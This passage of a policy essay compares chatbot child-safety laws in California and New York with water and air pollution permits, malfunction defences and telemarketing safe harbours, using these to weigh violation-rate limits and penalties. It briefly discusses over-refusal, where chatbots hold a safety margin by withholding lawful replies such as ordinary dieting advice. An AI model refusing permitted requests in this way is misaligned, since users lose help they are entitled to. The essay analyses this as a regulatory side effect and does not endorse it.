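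A strict rule can be narrow. EPIC wanted strict liability for injuries, but warned against regulating outputs that merely "relate to" self-harm, because that wording would also cover replies that discourage it. It suggested targeting outputs that "encourage" self-harm or "affirm" a user's decision to attempt it. Narrow wording matters more under strict liability, because an operator can't defend itself by showing that it took care if the rule covers a helpful reply.

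Operators may also withdraw when their revenue no longer covers their safety costs and penalties. This is the right result if the revenue reflects what the service is worth to its users. But many children use free services, so the revenue from them often doesn't reflect that worth, and an operator may drop them even though they benefit. The penalty makes things worse if these children then move to a chatbot that breaks the rule more often, though withdrawal prevents the harm if no such chatbot is available.

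Small firms spread the fixed costs of compliance, such as age checks and legal advice, over fewer replies. Their penalties are also less predictable. At $25,000 per violation, the startup with 10,000 replies a day owes an average of about $91,000 a year if the state finds every violation, but in about one year in 13 it owes $175,000 or more. Insurance could make these costs more predictable. Exempting small firms altogether would be hard to justify, because a violation does the same harm to a user whatever the company's size.

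### How water polluters respond to chance violations

American factories and sewage plants have long faced a similar problem. Their permits limit monthly discharges, but discharges vary with the weather and the microbes that treat the waste, and a state can fine a plant for exceeding the limit in a single month.

Horowitz (2001), in *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution*, analysed monthly records of the oxygen-consuming waste that plants released from 1992 to 1999. The main sample was 764 plants whose discharges had not changed suddenly, so that most of the remaining variation would be due to chance. The usual limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and average discharges were often around 6. Plants with more variable discharges polluted less on average. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006), in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, found the same relationship in national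 data and took it as strong evidence that plants leave a safety margin so that an unlucky month still falls within the limit.

Random variation explains only part of the gap. Horowitz predicted that, without it, plants would still discharge only about 60% of what their permits allow, mainly because of pressure from local communities. The median plant's estimated probability of violating its limit was below 1%. Small plants were more likely to violate than large ones, so the burden on small firms is not unique to software.

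Shimshack and Ward studied the effect of fines on 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states over 168 months between 1990 and 2004. On average, the mills discharged less than 40% of the oxygen-consuming waste they were permitted and about 30% of the suspended solids. The states imposed only 39 fines for these pollutants, roughly one for every 15 mill-months in violation, and the average fine was $32,700.

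After a state fined one mill, its other mills cut their discharges over the following year by about 6% for oxygen-consuming waste and 8% for solids. The comparison accounted for seasons, long-term trends and permanent differences between mills. When Shimshack and Ward randomly reassigned the fines among mills, the effect almost vanished, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

Even mills well below their limits responded. For oxygen-consuming waste, the response was larger at mills with a greater risk of an accidental violation, as the safety-margin explanation predicts. Solids showed no such pattern, perhaps because the same treatment removes both pollutants and the mills were mainly trying to control oxygen-consuming waste. An earlier study, *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005), estimated that one additional fine reduced a state's violation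 rate by about two-thirds the following year.

These results suggest that occasional, moderate fines can change a whole industry's behaviour without ruining anyone, at least where regulators can see the violations. They also support the worry about over-refusal. A mill's safety margin leaves the river cleaner than the law requires, whereas a chatbot would create its margin largely by withholding lawful replies, such as ordinary dieting advice, that are too close to forbidden ones.

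### California's AB 1064

AB 1064, with its ban on offering children companion chatbots "foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, would have put operators at the edge of a cliff. According to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), the list covered:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
- offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging a child from seeking help
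- encouraging a child to harm others or break the law
- sexually explicit interactions
- putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy or safety
- putting engagement ahead of the safeguards against any of these

On the strictest reading of "capable", the bill would have given an operator no reason to cut the rate of replies encouraging self-harm from one in a hundred to one in a billion. The obvious way to comply would have been to check ages and keep children out.

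Supporters, led by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, argued that the harms were "the direct result of design choices" by companies whose chatbots simulate intimacy. They cited lawsuits over the deaths of two boys, aged 14 and 16, and their own tests, in which chatbots readily produced sexual content and dangerous advice. The argument is convincing for features that a company can remove, such as a romantic persona, but less so for a general-purpose chatbot that occasionally produces such content despite being trained not to.

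An industry coalition led by CCIA gave the example of a child with an undisclosed eating disorder who asks for weight-loss tips, where the operator could be liable for a reply that would help another user. The coalition also asked what a chatbot should say to a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. Critics told Axios that companies and regulators would have to decide what is true. The coalition predicted that developers would restrict information or exclude minors, and that students would lose their customised tutors and translation tools.

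The bill passed the Assembly by 60 votes to 8 and the Senate by 31 to 6. TechNet then ran social media advertisements urging the public to ask for a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025). In his veto message, Governor Newsom warned of a possible total ban and argued that young people need to practise using AI safely. He also promised to work on another bill. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

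A total ban was possible but avoidable. The bill counted a chatbot as a companion only if it retained a user's information to personalise the conversation, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and kept up a dialogue on personal matters. An operator could have switched off memory for children's accounts and argued that its chatbot was no longer a companion. Switching off memory works every time, unlike controlling a model's choice of words. Children would have lost personalised tutors but kept general chatbots. The operator would still have relied on a court's reading of the definition, and a cautious company might have excluded children anyway.

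According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1119, Common Sense Media and OpenAI then jointly proposed a ballot measure, but halted it after child-safety groups and others criticised its content and the decision to bypass the legislature. SB 1119 came next and includes a duty to take reasonable measures.

### The lobbying over New York's act

New York's bill passed the Assembly unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, and its sponsor there, Alex Bores, presented it as a way to prevent deaths. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, counted endorsements of the bill from more than 20 organisations and over 300 mental health practitioners. Common Sense Media's *Advanced AI Chatbots* argued that general-purpose chatbots need the same rules as companion chatbots, because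 children who start with homework and move on to personal matters may take the replies as advice from a trusted friend.

Opponents called the bill a ban. So did the New York State Senate, which passed it, in the headline of a press release, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026). CCIA (2026) asked for a veto, arguing that companies could not tell in advance whether they complied. For example, it said, the prohibition on encouraging a child to self-isolate might cover basic public health warnings. It predicted that minors would lose adaptive tutors and special-education tools and would move to foreign or grey-market companions, but gave no figures for either prediction. It also wanted the bill to protect only children under 13.

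*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from the Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected that well-meaning operators would face penalties with no chance to fix the problem first, and that students from poorer families would lose the most if tutoring chatbots disappeared. The memo addressed an earlier version of the bill, which allowed private lawsuits with punitive damages and restricted words such as "I" and "me". The signed act contains neither provision and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, as the council preferred.

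CCIA complained about wording that covered putting flattery ahead of the user's safety. The signed act is broader, since the New York State Senate's final text covers flattery of any kind. An overly warm compliment therefore carries the same maximum penalty as a message promoting suicide, though it does far less harm. The fine can match the harm only if the attorney general and the courts use their discretion.

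The act exempts chatbots offered solely for research or technical assistance, but only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". This exemption might protect some homework tools. Read literally, though, the condition is another zero-tolerance rule, because a tutor built on a language model will occasionally answer an off-topic question, and a single such answer would show that it doesn't qualify.

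## How pollution permits handle discharges that vary by chance

American paper mills discharge less than their permits allow, and the permit limits already include an allowance for chance. Regulators can provide this allowance by setting the limit higher, by letting a few measurements exceed it each year, or by judging air or water on a figure such as its fourth-worst day. All three methods tolerate some bad days, but they differ in what counts as a violation, and lawmakers face the same choice with chatbots.

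### Setting a limit from a well-run plant

Under the Clean Water Act, many permit limits depend on what a good treatment system can achieve. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculates these limits for whole industries. EPA's *Technical Development Document for the Final Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* shows the calculations for meat and poultry plants.

One limit covers biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), a measure of how much oxygen the waste will take from the water. EPA started with poultry plants that used the treatment system it was considering. Nine of them had usable BOD averages, which ranged from 1.77 to 19.40 milligrams per litre, with a median of 7.0. EPA then picked a plant close to the median that had supplied individual readings and fitted a statistical distribution to those readings, which gave a long-term average of 7.98.

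Even a well-run plant exceeds its average discharge on many days, so EPA set daily and monthly limits by multiplying the average by a separate variability factor for each. The daily factor, 3.25, is the 99th percentile of daily readings divided by the average, and it gives a limit of 26 milligrams per litre after rounding up. The monthly factor, 1.96, is the 95th percentile of monthly averages divided by the same average, and it gives a limit of 16 milligrams per litre.

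The monthly limit stops plants from treating the daily limit as a target. A plant that discharged 25 milligrams per litre every day would never break the daily limit, but it would pollute three times as much as the plant used in the calculation. To keep its monthly average at 16, a plant has to balance each day near 26 with others well below 16.

If daily readings were independent, high and low readings would largely cancel out over a month. A monthly factor of about 1.2 would then be enough for a plant that measured every day, and about 1.6 for one that measured weekly. EPA's factor is higher partly because EPA raised the limits to account for autocorrelation, the tendency of high readings to follow high readings.

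The choice of which plants to measure can affect a limit more than the choice of percentile. According to EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010), the usual monthly limit for suspended solids from a town's sewage works is 30 milligrams per litre. Congress wanted to spare small towns with older systems, such as treatment ponds, the cost of rebuilding them, so states may set the limit for ponds at the level that local ponds achieve 90% of the time. That level was 37 milligrams per litre in Illinois and 120 in South Dakota.

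### How many breaches a well-run plant should expect

EPA modelled the readings with a version of the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the readings follow a bell curve. Most readings are then modest and a few are very high. If the logarithms have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the average reading is e^(*μ* + *σ*²/2) and the 99th percentile is e^(*μ* + 2.326*σ*). Dividing the second by the first gives the daily factor:

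e^(2.326*σ* − *σ*²/2).

A plain lognormal distribution with *σ* = 0.58 gives EPA's factor of 3.25. With an average of 7.98, the daily value would be below 6.75 on half of all days.

A plant that matches this distribution has about a 1% chance of an exceedance (a measurement above the permit's daily limit) on any given day. If it measures daily, it would average 3.65 exceedances a year, and if days are independent, it has a 2.6% chance of a year without one. It would also exceed the monthly limit about three times every five years on average. Measuring weekly instead of daily would cut the recorded exceedances of the daily limit to an average of about one every two years, even though the plant's discharge would be the same.

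Companies have often asked EPA to treat such a plant as compliant if it exceeds the daily limit on one day in 100 and the monthly limit in one month in 20, but EPA refuses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions applicable to all permits*, any noncompliance with a permit violates the Clean Water Act. The 100th percentile of a lognormal distribution is infinite, so EPA had to base the limits on lower percentiles, but it does not regard them as permission to fail at a set rate. EPA believes a plant exceeds its limits either because something beyond its control went wrong, for which the law has a separate defence, or because it ran its system badly. Two federal appeals courts accepted this reasoning, in 1989 and 2002.

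This is hard to reconcile with the statistics, though. EPA's data came from plants it had selected as well run, and it had excluded start-ups, upsets and periods of permit violation. By definition, about 1% of the remaining readings lie above their 99th percentile. EPA could reply that even good plants have small lapses, and that an engineer who investigates a high reading will usually find a cause and can fix it.

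A plant can also exceed the limit less often by lowering its average discharge concentration. With the same relative variation, a plant that averaged 4.2 milligrams per litre would exceed the daily limit about once in ten years. Three of the nine plants on EPA's list already averaged less than that, so near-perfect compliance was possible, though presumably expensive for the other six. EPA also feared that any further allowance would slow enforcement with detailed factual disputes.

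### When a bad month counts as 30 violations

A plant can break a monthly limit without doing anything unlawful on any particular day. In *United States v. Amoco Oil Co.* (W.D. Mo. 1984), the government gave the example of a monthly limit of 10 and weekly readings of 9, 14, 8 and 12, which average 10.75. At the time, the Clean Water Act set a maximum penalty of $10,000 "per day of such violation", and Amoco argued that a violation that fell on no particular day could carry no penalty. The court disagreed and counted every day of the month as a day of violation.

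The leading decision is the Fourth Circuit's *Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Inc. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd* (1986). Gwaltney, a pork packer in Virginia, had broken monthly limits in 22 separate months. The trial judge counted these as 653 days of violation and added 13 days for broken daily limits in other months. At $10,000 a day, the maximum penalty was $6.66 million, and he imposed $1,285,322.

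Gwaltney wanted a violation of the monthly average limit to count as one day of violation. It described a plant that discharges 98% of its monthly average limit on 29 days and 180% on one day, without breaking the daily limit. The month's average is less than 1% over the limit, but the maximum penalty would be $300,000 if every day of the month counted. The appeals court responded with the example of a plant that stays just under its daily limit all month but far exceeds its monthly limit. Under Gwaltney's rule, that plant would risk only $10,000, while a plant that discharged slightly more each day, breaking the daily limit 30 times, would risk $300,000. The court preferred a high maximum because a judge can always impose less. The Supreme Court later vacated the decision over a separate question about when private groups may sue.

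In *Atlantic States Legal Foundation, Inc. v. Tyson Foods, Inc.* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit counted months in the same way. By then Congress had raised the maximum fine to $25,000 a day for each violation, so a 30-day month in violation could cost $750,000 per pollutant. The court did not allow a second fine for exceeding the daily limit for the same pollutant in the same month, because one discharge may cause both violations. It also held that some penalty was mandatory, even though Tyson had spent $2.5 million on a new treatment system. Tyson could have closed the plant until the system was ready.

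The Third Circuit was less comfortable with this method in a case against the steelmaker Allegheny Ludlum. The company complained that in each of two months, a single incident had pushed the average of four samples over the limit, although the other three samples were lawful. The judges called Gwaltney's reasoning "incomplete" and doubted that a month of moderate excess should carry a maximum penalty 30 times as high as the worst imaginable day. They kept the method for calculating the maximum, but told trial judges to set the actual penalty by comparing the month with a serious daily violation.

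Some courts have counted violations differently. The Environmental Law Reporter (1987) describes a case about lead in petrol in which the court counted a violation of a quarterly average limit as one day of violation, not the 90 that EPA wanted. As with California's and New York's chatbot laws, the penalty depended heavily on a unit that the legislature had not defined.

When a plant fails to report its discharges, a court can presume that it violated its permit. Simkins Industries, a Maryland paper mill, had not filed its quarterly reports. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1987), the court presumed that the mill had violated its permit throughout a three-year period, which carried a maximum penalty of $9.77 million, and imposed a penalty of $977,000. A similar presumption would discourage chatbot operators from deleting their logs.

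### Which violations get attention first

Although every exceedance is a violation, regulators do not treat all exceedances as equally urgent. They use published thresholds, long known as the criteria for significant noncompliance, to pick out the serious cases. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Noncompliance and program reporting by the Director* (2018) calls these cases Category I. A plant can fall into it in two ways:

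- its monthly average reaches 1.4 times the limit in two months out of six, or 1.2 times for more dangerous pollutants such as cyanide and most organic chemicals
- its monthly average exceeds the limit by any amount in four months out of six

Other violations also qualify, including late reports and discharges that kill fish. EPA publishes the list every quarter. A discharger that stays below the thresholds can still be liable, and the Code of Federal Regulations lets the regulator decide whether to act.

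These thresholds separate bad luck from bad management quite well. Suppose a plant has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit in any month, the rate EPA's method implies, and its months are independent. Its chance of exceeding the limit at least four times in six months is less than one in 10,000. A plant that exceeds the limit in half of all months has a 34% chance of doing so. For the poultry plant, if monthly averages are also lognormal, the chance of reaching 1.4 times the limit twice in six months is about one in 1,000.

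American water law therefore combines a strict rule with selective enforcement, which helps explain why Shimshack and Ward found only one fine for every 15 months in which a mill was in violation. A company that has one bad month in an otherwise good year has broken the law, but the regulator will probably do little about it. This arrangement is weak because it relies on the regulator's restraint. Private groups can also sue, as Gwaltney and Tyson discovered, and they don't have to follow the regulator's priorities.

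### Rules that let some measurements fail

The European Union's 1991 directive on urban waste water limits BOD to 25 milligrams per litre in each sample, but lets a treatment works fail some samples every year. The number of failures allowed depends on how many samples the works takes. These are some of the rows in the directive's table.

| Samples in a year | Samples that may fail | Share that may fail |
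|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 | 1 | 14% to 25% |
| 8 to 16 | 2 | 13% to 25% |
| 17 to 28 | 3 | 11% to 18% |
| 41 to 53 | 5 | 9% to 12% |
| 96 to 110 | 9 | 8% to 9% |
| 351 to 365 | 25 | 7% |

The permitted share of failed samples falls as the number of samples rises because a small set is more likely to have a high failure rate by chance. In each of these rows, a works that fails 5% of the time in the long run has at least a 95% chance of passing in a given year.

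A failing BOD sample may not exceed twice the limit under normal operating conditions, and a failing suspended solids sample may not exceed two and a half times the limit. Nitrogen and phosphorus have no table of permitted failures, because the directive judges them by annual average. The 2024 recast of the directive, which replaces the old version in August 2027, keeps the system of permitted failures.

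A European town with the same discharge as EPA's poultry plant and daily sampling would average about four readings a year above 25 milligrams per litre, and the table would allow 25 such readings. It would exceed the absolute maximum of 50 milligrams per litre about once in ten years. The American plant, with a nearly identical limit of 26, would breach it three or four times a year on average.

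Air-quality law also permits some failures. EU countries must keep coarse particulates (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) below a daily average of 50 micrograms per cubic metre on all but 35 days a year. From 2030 the limit will be 45 on all but 18 days. The rule applies to the air people breathe, so it binds governments, which must decide which cars, stoves and factories to restrict.

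American regulators also sometimes allow failures by a single source. In a notice of violation against an Ohio power plant, EPA cites a state rule on how dark chimney smoke may be. The smoke may exceed the normal limit of 20% opacity for up to six consecutive minutes in any hour, but never 60%, averaged over six minutes. Like the European rule on BOD, this one allows occasional small failures but sets a firm limit on how bad they can be.

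### Judging by the fourth-worst day

The American standard for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, uses the highest eight-hour average of each day. It excludes the three worst days of each year and averages the fourth-worst over three years. That average must not exceed 0.070 parts per million. An area with fourth-worst days of 0.068, 0.074 and 0.067 passes because they average just under 0.070, even though the second year alone would have failed.

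Within a single year, requiring the fourth-worst day to be within the limit is the same as allowing three exceedances. Averaging across years stops one hot summer from deciding the outcome and lets a good year partly offset a bad one. It also makes the size of an exceedance matter, but only on the fourth-worst day. The three worst days could be twice as bad without affecting the result.

The measurement period also matters. The older standard, 0.12 parts per million over one hour according to FindLaw's copy of a court opinion, remained in place until 1997. A short, sharp peak can exceed a one-hour limit but barely raise an eight-hour average. A lawmaker who limits a chatbot's violation rate would likewise have to choose whether to measure it over an hour, a day or a month.

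### What changes when the discharge is text

EPA's method needs a quantity that can be higher or lower, but a reply either breaks a rule or doesn't, so a regulator could instead apply the method to the daily number of violations. The example service averages 10 a day. If violations are independent, the 99th percentile is 18 a day, and the 95th percentile for a 30-day month is about 329. If these were the limits, an operator that never exceeded them would be in full compliance.

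These limits depend on how violations cluster. If the same average of 10 violations a day comes in independent bursts of 100, the 99th percentile of the daily count is 100 and the 95th percentile of the monthly count is 600. A regulator who assumed that individual violations were independent and set the daily limit at 18 would put the operator in breach on about 35 days a year. EPA adjusted for autocorrelation, a milder form of this problem, but it had years of plant readings to work from.

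EPA's argument that every exceedance has a cause also fits chatbots badly. The example service exceeds the daily limit of 18 violations two or three times a year through random sampling alone, and an engineer could study each of those days and find nothing to repair. But the operator, like a plant, can aim lower. If it cut its average from 10 violations a day to 7.4, it would exceed the limit about once in ten years. An operator can therefore meet a limit of this kind without a perfect model.

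A monthly limit would again raise the question from the Gwaltney case of how to count violations. Suppose New York adopted the limit of 329, kept its maximum of $25,000 per violation, and caught the example service giving 330 unlawful replies in a month. The maximum penalty would be $25,000 if the month counted as one violation, $750,000 if each day counted, and $8.25 million if every unlawful reply counted. It might be fairer to penalize only the replies above the limit, in this case a single reply. The statute would have to specify which method applies.

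Measurement is much harder for chatbots. Wastewater mixes, so a few litres can represent a whole day's discharge, but a small sample of separate replies will usually miss the unlawful ones. A regulator can't enforce a limit of 18 a day unless somebody checks most of the traffic or can reliably estimate the total from part of it.

Some users search for prompts that expose a chatbot's weaknesses, whereas a plant's incoming waste varies with the weather and the production schedule. The European directive excludes extreme readings caused by heavy rain. A chatbot law could similarly exclude replies that users worked hard to elicit, but it would need to define them, and operators would have an incentive to classify every awkward reply that way.

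An operator can also lower its violation rate without preventing any violations. If the example service added 10 million automatic replies a day suggesting conversation titles, its rate would halve, but users would still receive the same 10 unlawful replies. Water regulators call this dilution. According to EPA's manual, their main remedy is to express most limits as a mass of pollutant instead of a concentration. At a sewage works designed for 2 million gallons a day, a limit of 30 milligrams per litre becomes 500 pounds a day, however much clean water the operator adds.

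Setting a fixed limit on a chatbot's total violations, the equivalent of limiting a pollutant's mass, would penalise a safe operator for attracting more users, including users who leave a worse competitor. It would be better to calculate the violation rate only over relevant conversations, such as those in which a child mentions self-harm, so that adding title suggestions would not change the rate.

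Models also change much faster than treatment systems. EPA based its poultry limits on readings from 1999 to 2003 and could reasonably expect the same technology to be in use for years. OpenAI's failure rate on long conversations about self-harm tripled within two months when the company changed models. A three-year average like the one for ozone would combine results from several models that users can no longer choose, and it would be slow to show that a model was bad.

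### Matching the rule to the harm

Pollution limits work well when harm depends on the total dose. A river can absorb a little oxygen-consuming waste from any one plant. Some chatbot harms are similar. One flattering reply does almost nothing to a child, but thousands over a year may make the child dependent on the chatbot or unused to criticism. Penalising each compliment, as New York's act may do, makes as little sense as fining a plant for each gram of waste. A limit on the monthly average suits this harm better. Ideally it would apply to each user as well as to the whole service, because an acceptable service-wide average can hide a small group of children who receive most of the flattery.

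Encouraging self-harm is different because a single reply may contribute to someone's death. The average violation rate still matters for prevention, since halving it should roughly halve the expected number of injuries, but a service's compliance with its monthly limit does not help the family of someone who died. The American water permit is the best of the three models for this kind of output. A regulator would set the limit from the record of the best operators and treat every exceedance as a breach, without a list of permitted failures. Victims should be able to claim damages whether or not the operator met the limit, because a measure of overall care is a poor guide to what the operator owes a particular person.

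A daily limit is most useful against sudden failures that affect many people, such as a faulty update that makes a chatbot claim to be human for an afternoon. If the example service had 100 extra violations on one day, it would far exceed a daily limit of 18, but its monthly total would rise only from 300 to 400. The monthly limit of 600 already allows for bursts of 100, so that month would look normal.

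The worst outputs, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, need a maximum that no allowance can override, like Ohio's 60% limit on smoke. One such reply could do more harm than millions of milder violations. A rule that ignored the three worst days, as the ozone standard does, would ignore the days with the most harmful replies. A law could use severity grades to help decide which violations to tolerate at a certain rate and which to forbid outright. OpenAI already separates mild lapses from serious ones in its tests on coding work.

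Standards like those for ozone and particulates might be most useful for chatbots if they applied to the whole market. No single operator controls how many children in a state receive replies that encourage disordered eating, just as no single factory controls a city's smog. A state could estimate that number across all chatbots every year, average out unusual events, and tighten the limits on individual operators if the number stayed too high. The estimates would also show whether a strict rule had reduced the harm or only moved children to services the regulator doesn't monitor.

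## Defences for violations that occur despite care

A law can set a penalty for every violation and still excuse some. American water permits excuse a plant when something outside its control goes wrong. Debt collectors can escape liability for honest mistakes if they had procedures to prevent such mistakes. Telemarketers may abandon up to 3% of their calls. The recent chatbot laws are less detailed. Some require only reasonable measures or give the operator time to fix a problem, while New York's has no general defence of reasonable care.

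### Upsets at treatment plants

EPA refuses to treat one bad day in 100 as compliance and points instead to a separate defence for "upsets". Its permit regulations define an upset as an exceptional incident in which a plant unintentionally and temporarily breaks a technology-based limit (the kind EPA set for poultry plants) because of factors beyond the plant's reasonable control. The definition excludes violations caused by operator error, badly designed or inadequate equipment, skipped maintenance or careless operation.

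The plant bears the burden of proof. Using signed logs from the time, or other relevant evidence, it has to show that:

- an upset occurred, and the plant can identify its cause
- the plant was operating properly
- the plant notified the regulator within 24 hours of learning of the upset
- the plant took all reasonable steps to limit any harm

It can't argue that it would have had to cut production to stay within the limit.

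Ordinary variability doesn't qualify as an upset, because a reading that is high by chance has no exceptional cause for the plant to identify. The limit's variability factor already allows for such readings, so excusing them as upsets would give the plant the same allowance twice.

The defence exists because of a 1977 case in which the Ninth Circuit ordered EPA to add an upset clause to Marathon Oil's permit. At the time, the Clean Water Act required only the best practicable technology. The court reasoned that a permit with no excuse for equipment failure required more than that technology could achieve.

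Ten years later, the Ninth Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Company of California* (1987) showed how narrow the defence is. Union Oil's refinery near San Francisco had allegedly exceeded its limits 76 times in five years. The trial judge excused all 76, about 50 of them because of heavy rain. He excused a few others as "very unusual human errors", given how many readings had been acceptable.

The appeals court reversed the ruling on 74 of the 76. California had never put an upset clause in the permit, and states may omit one. The court added that the rain would not have been an upset anyway. The refinery's storm basins were built for a storm that comes about once in ten years. If each year has a one-in-ten chance of a bigger storm, a plant has a 96% chance of at least one in 30 years. The court also refused to weigh the errors against the good readings, because the act and its regulations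 "make no provision for 'rare' violations". The Supreme Court vacated the decision in 1988, but the Ninth Circuit reinstated it the same year.

Union Oil also blamed some of the reported exceedances on faulty sampling. The court held the company to its own reports because excusing sampling errors would reward sloppy laboratory work. The same rule would be harsh for chatbots. If an automated labeller wrongly flags one lawful reply in 10,000, the example service would report about 1,000 false violations a day along with its ten real ones, and it could not contest the false ones.

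An upset defence could still help a chatbot operator in a few cases. Suppose the example service's model breaks a rule once in 10,000 replies, and its filters catch 99% of those violations. If a supplier's power failure disables the filters for an hour, about 42 unlawful replies get through. The operator can name the cause and show when it began and ended, though a regulator would ask why the chatbot kept running without its filters. The defence could never cover the ten violations that get past working filters on a normal day.

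The defence also depends on why the limit exists. EPA considered extending the defence to limits based on how much pollution a river can take, but decided against it because those limits protect the water and must be met at all times. A legislature could make the same distinction, allowing the defence for a rule against flattery but not for one against encouraging suicide.

### Malfunctions under the Clean Air Act

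Courts have spent almost two decades deciding whether EPA may excuse air pollution violations caused by malfunctions at all. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews national air rules, struck down a regulation that lifted the limits on hazardous pollutants during start-ups, shutdowns and malfunctions. It held that the Clean Air Act requires limits to apply continuously. In 2014 the same court rejected a defence that spared polluters from fines for unavoidable malfunctions. It held that Congress had left judges to decide the appropriate penalty.

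EPA read these decisions as ruling out most such defences. In 2015 it told states to remove malfunction provisions from their air-quality plans, and in 2023 it rescinded an emergency defence that dated from 1992. The D.C. Circuit threw out most of the 2015 demand, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Delivers EPA a Loss on Startup, Shutdown, and Malfunction Waivers* (2024) describes, and then reversed the 2023 rescission in *SSM Litigation Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025).

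The 2025 decision depends on the difference between an exemption, a complete defence and a limit on remedies. An exemption suspends the rule for a time. A complete defence leaves the rule in force but removes liability if the defendant proves the excuse. Under a limit on remedies, the defendant is still liable, but the judge cannot impose certain penalties. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA may create a complete defence, but it may not suspend the emission limits or restrict the remedies a judge can award.

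EPA restored the emergency defence in its *Withdrawal of Title V Emergency Affirmative Defense Rule* (2026), signed on 28 May. A facility must again prove that a sudden and reasonably unforeseeable event beyond its control caused the excess emissions, and that it was operating properly and took all reasonable steps to minimise them. In its announcement, EPA (2026) promised to stop punishing "good faith operators", which makes the defence sound broader than it is, because good faith alone proves none of these things. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law warns in *EPA Restores Emergency Related Affirmative Defense for Exceeding Emissions Limits* that the change weakens the incentive to prevent emissions. How much it weakens it probably depends on how strictly courts apply the burden of proof. ArentFox Schiff notes in *EPA Reinstates Title V Emergency Affirmative Defense Provision* that malfunction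 provisions in state plans remain a separate matter.

A legislature writing a chatbot law could choose any of these devices, but a limit on remedies is better if it wants to spare careful operators from fines and still let courts order repairs. Under a complete defence, a court that accepts the excuse finds no violation, so it has no basis for ordering repairs.

### Good-faith errors by debt collectors

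Under the federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a collector that breaks the rules owes the debtor any actual damages and up to $1,000 more. It owes nothing if it proves that the violation was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error despite having "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid any such error".

This defence doesn't require an exceptional event. A clerk's typing mistake can qualify, although a similar mistake at a water plant could not be an upset. The collector's case depends on whether it already had procedures suited to the error that occurred. A chatbot operator with a similar defence could not excuse the chatbot's claim to be a doctor by pointing to its filter for sexual content.

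The defence does not cover misunderstandings of the act. In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), a law firm had told a homeowner that it would assume her debt was valid unless she disputed it in writing. The trial court found the requirement to dispute in writing unlawful. The Supreme Court held that the firm could not rely on the defence, even if it had honestly misread the act. By the same logic, an operator could not rely on the defence if it decided that praising a child's essay was not flattery and a court later disagreed.

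The defence fits random chatbot failures well, because nobody intends them and filters are procedures to avoid them. Its weakness is that it sets no maximum violation rate. An operator with impressive procedures and a violation rate of one in 1,000 would still send 10,000 unlawful replies a day at the example service's volume. At some failure rate, a court would have to decide that the procedures are not reasonably adapted to avoid errors, but the statute doesn't specify that rate.

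### The 3% allowance for abandoned calls

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sets a number for telemarketers. Many of them use predictive dialers, which call several people for each available salesperson. Sometimes more people answer than the staff can talk to, and the rest hear silence or a hang-up. The FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2008) treats a call as abandoned if no salesperson is on the line within two seconds of the end of the person's greeting. It accepts that some abandoned calls are unavoidable with these dialers.

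The rule forbids every abandoned call, but it also contains a safe harbour, a set of conditions that protect a telemarketer from liability. The telemarketer must:

- abandon no more than 3% of the calls that a person answers
- let the phone ring for 15 seconds or four rings
- play a recording with the seller's name and phone number whenever no salesperson is free in time
- keep records that show it met these conditions

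At first, the 3% limit applied to each day. In 2008 the FTC changed the period to 30 days of a single calling campaign, because the daily limit made predictive dialers practically unusable with short lists. Suppose a campaign reaches 100 people a day and abandons 2% of calls in the long run. By chance, it would exceed a daily limit of 3% about one day in seven. Over 30 days, with 3,000 answered calls, it would exceed the limit only about once in 10,000 periods. Because the rate is measured separately for each campaign, a company can't offset a high rate in one campaign with low rates in others.

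The safe harbour is useful to the FTC only if the agency can check the records. The FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024) lists difficulty obtaining call records among the main obstacles to enforcement. The amended rule now requires telemarketers to record what happened to each call, including whether it was connected or dropped, and to keep the records for five years instead of two.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the same percentage differently. *TCPA Tools Necessary for Compliance* quotes the FCC's rule as forbidding a campaign to abandon more than 3% of answered calls over 30 days. Because this standard is based on a rate, whoever brings the case would normally have to prove that the rate was too high. Under the FTC's rule, one abandoned call is a violation unless the telemarketer shows that it met all the conditions.

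Under the FTC's approach, a campaign with 100,000 answered calls may abandon 3,000, but if it abandons one more, it loses the safe harbour and risks a penalty for all 3,001. In practice, penalties per call have been tiny. Voice-Mail Broadcasting agreed to a $3 million penalty for more than 46 million abandoned calls, or less than seven cents each, and the FTC suspended all but $180,000 because the company couldn't pay.

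A chatbot law could tolerate one violation in 100,000 replies over 30 days. The example service would then be allowed 3,000 violations and would commit about 300. If a bad update pushed it to 3,001, applying New York's maximum penalty of $25,000 to every violation would cost the operator about $75 million. Penalising only the one violation above the limit would cost $25,000.

Two features of the telephone rule are harder to copy. A dialer automatically logs each call it drops, but a chatbot operator has no such record of which replies were unlawful. The recording also makes each dropped call less harmful by telling the person who called. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot might be a crisis-line number shown beside every conversation about self-harm, including those in which the model replies badly.

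### Reasonable measures and time to cure

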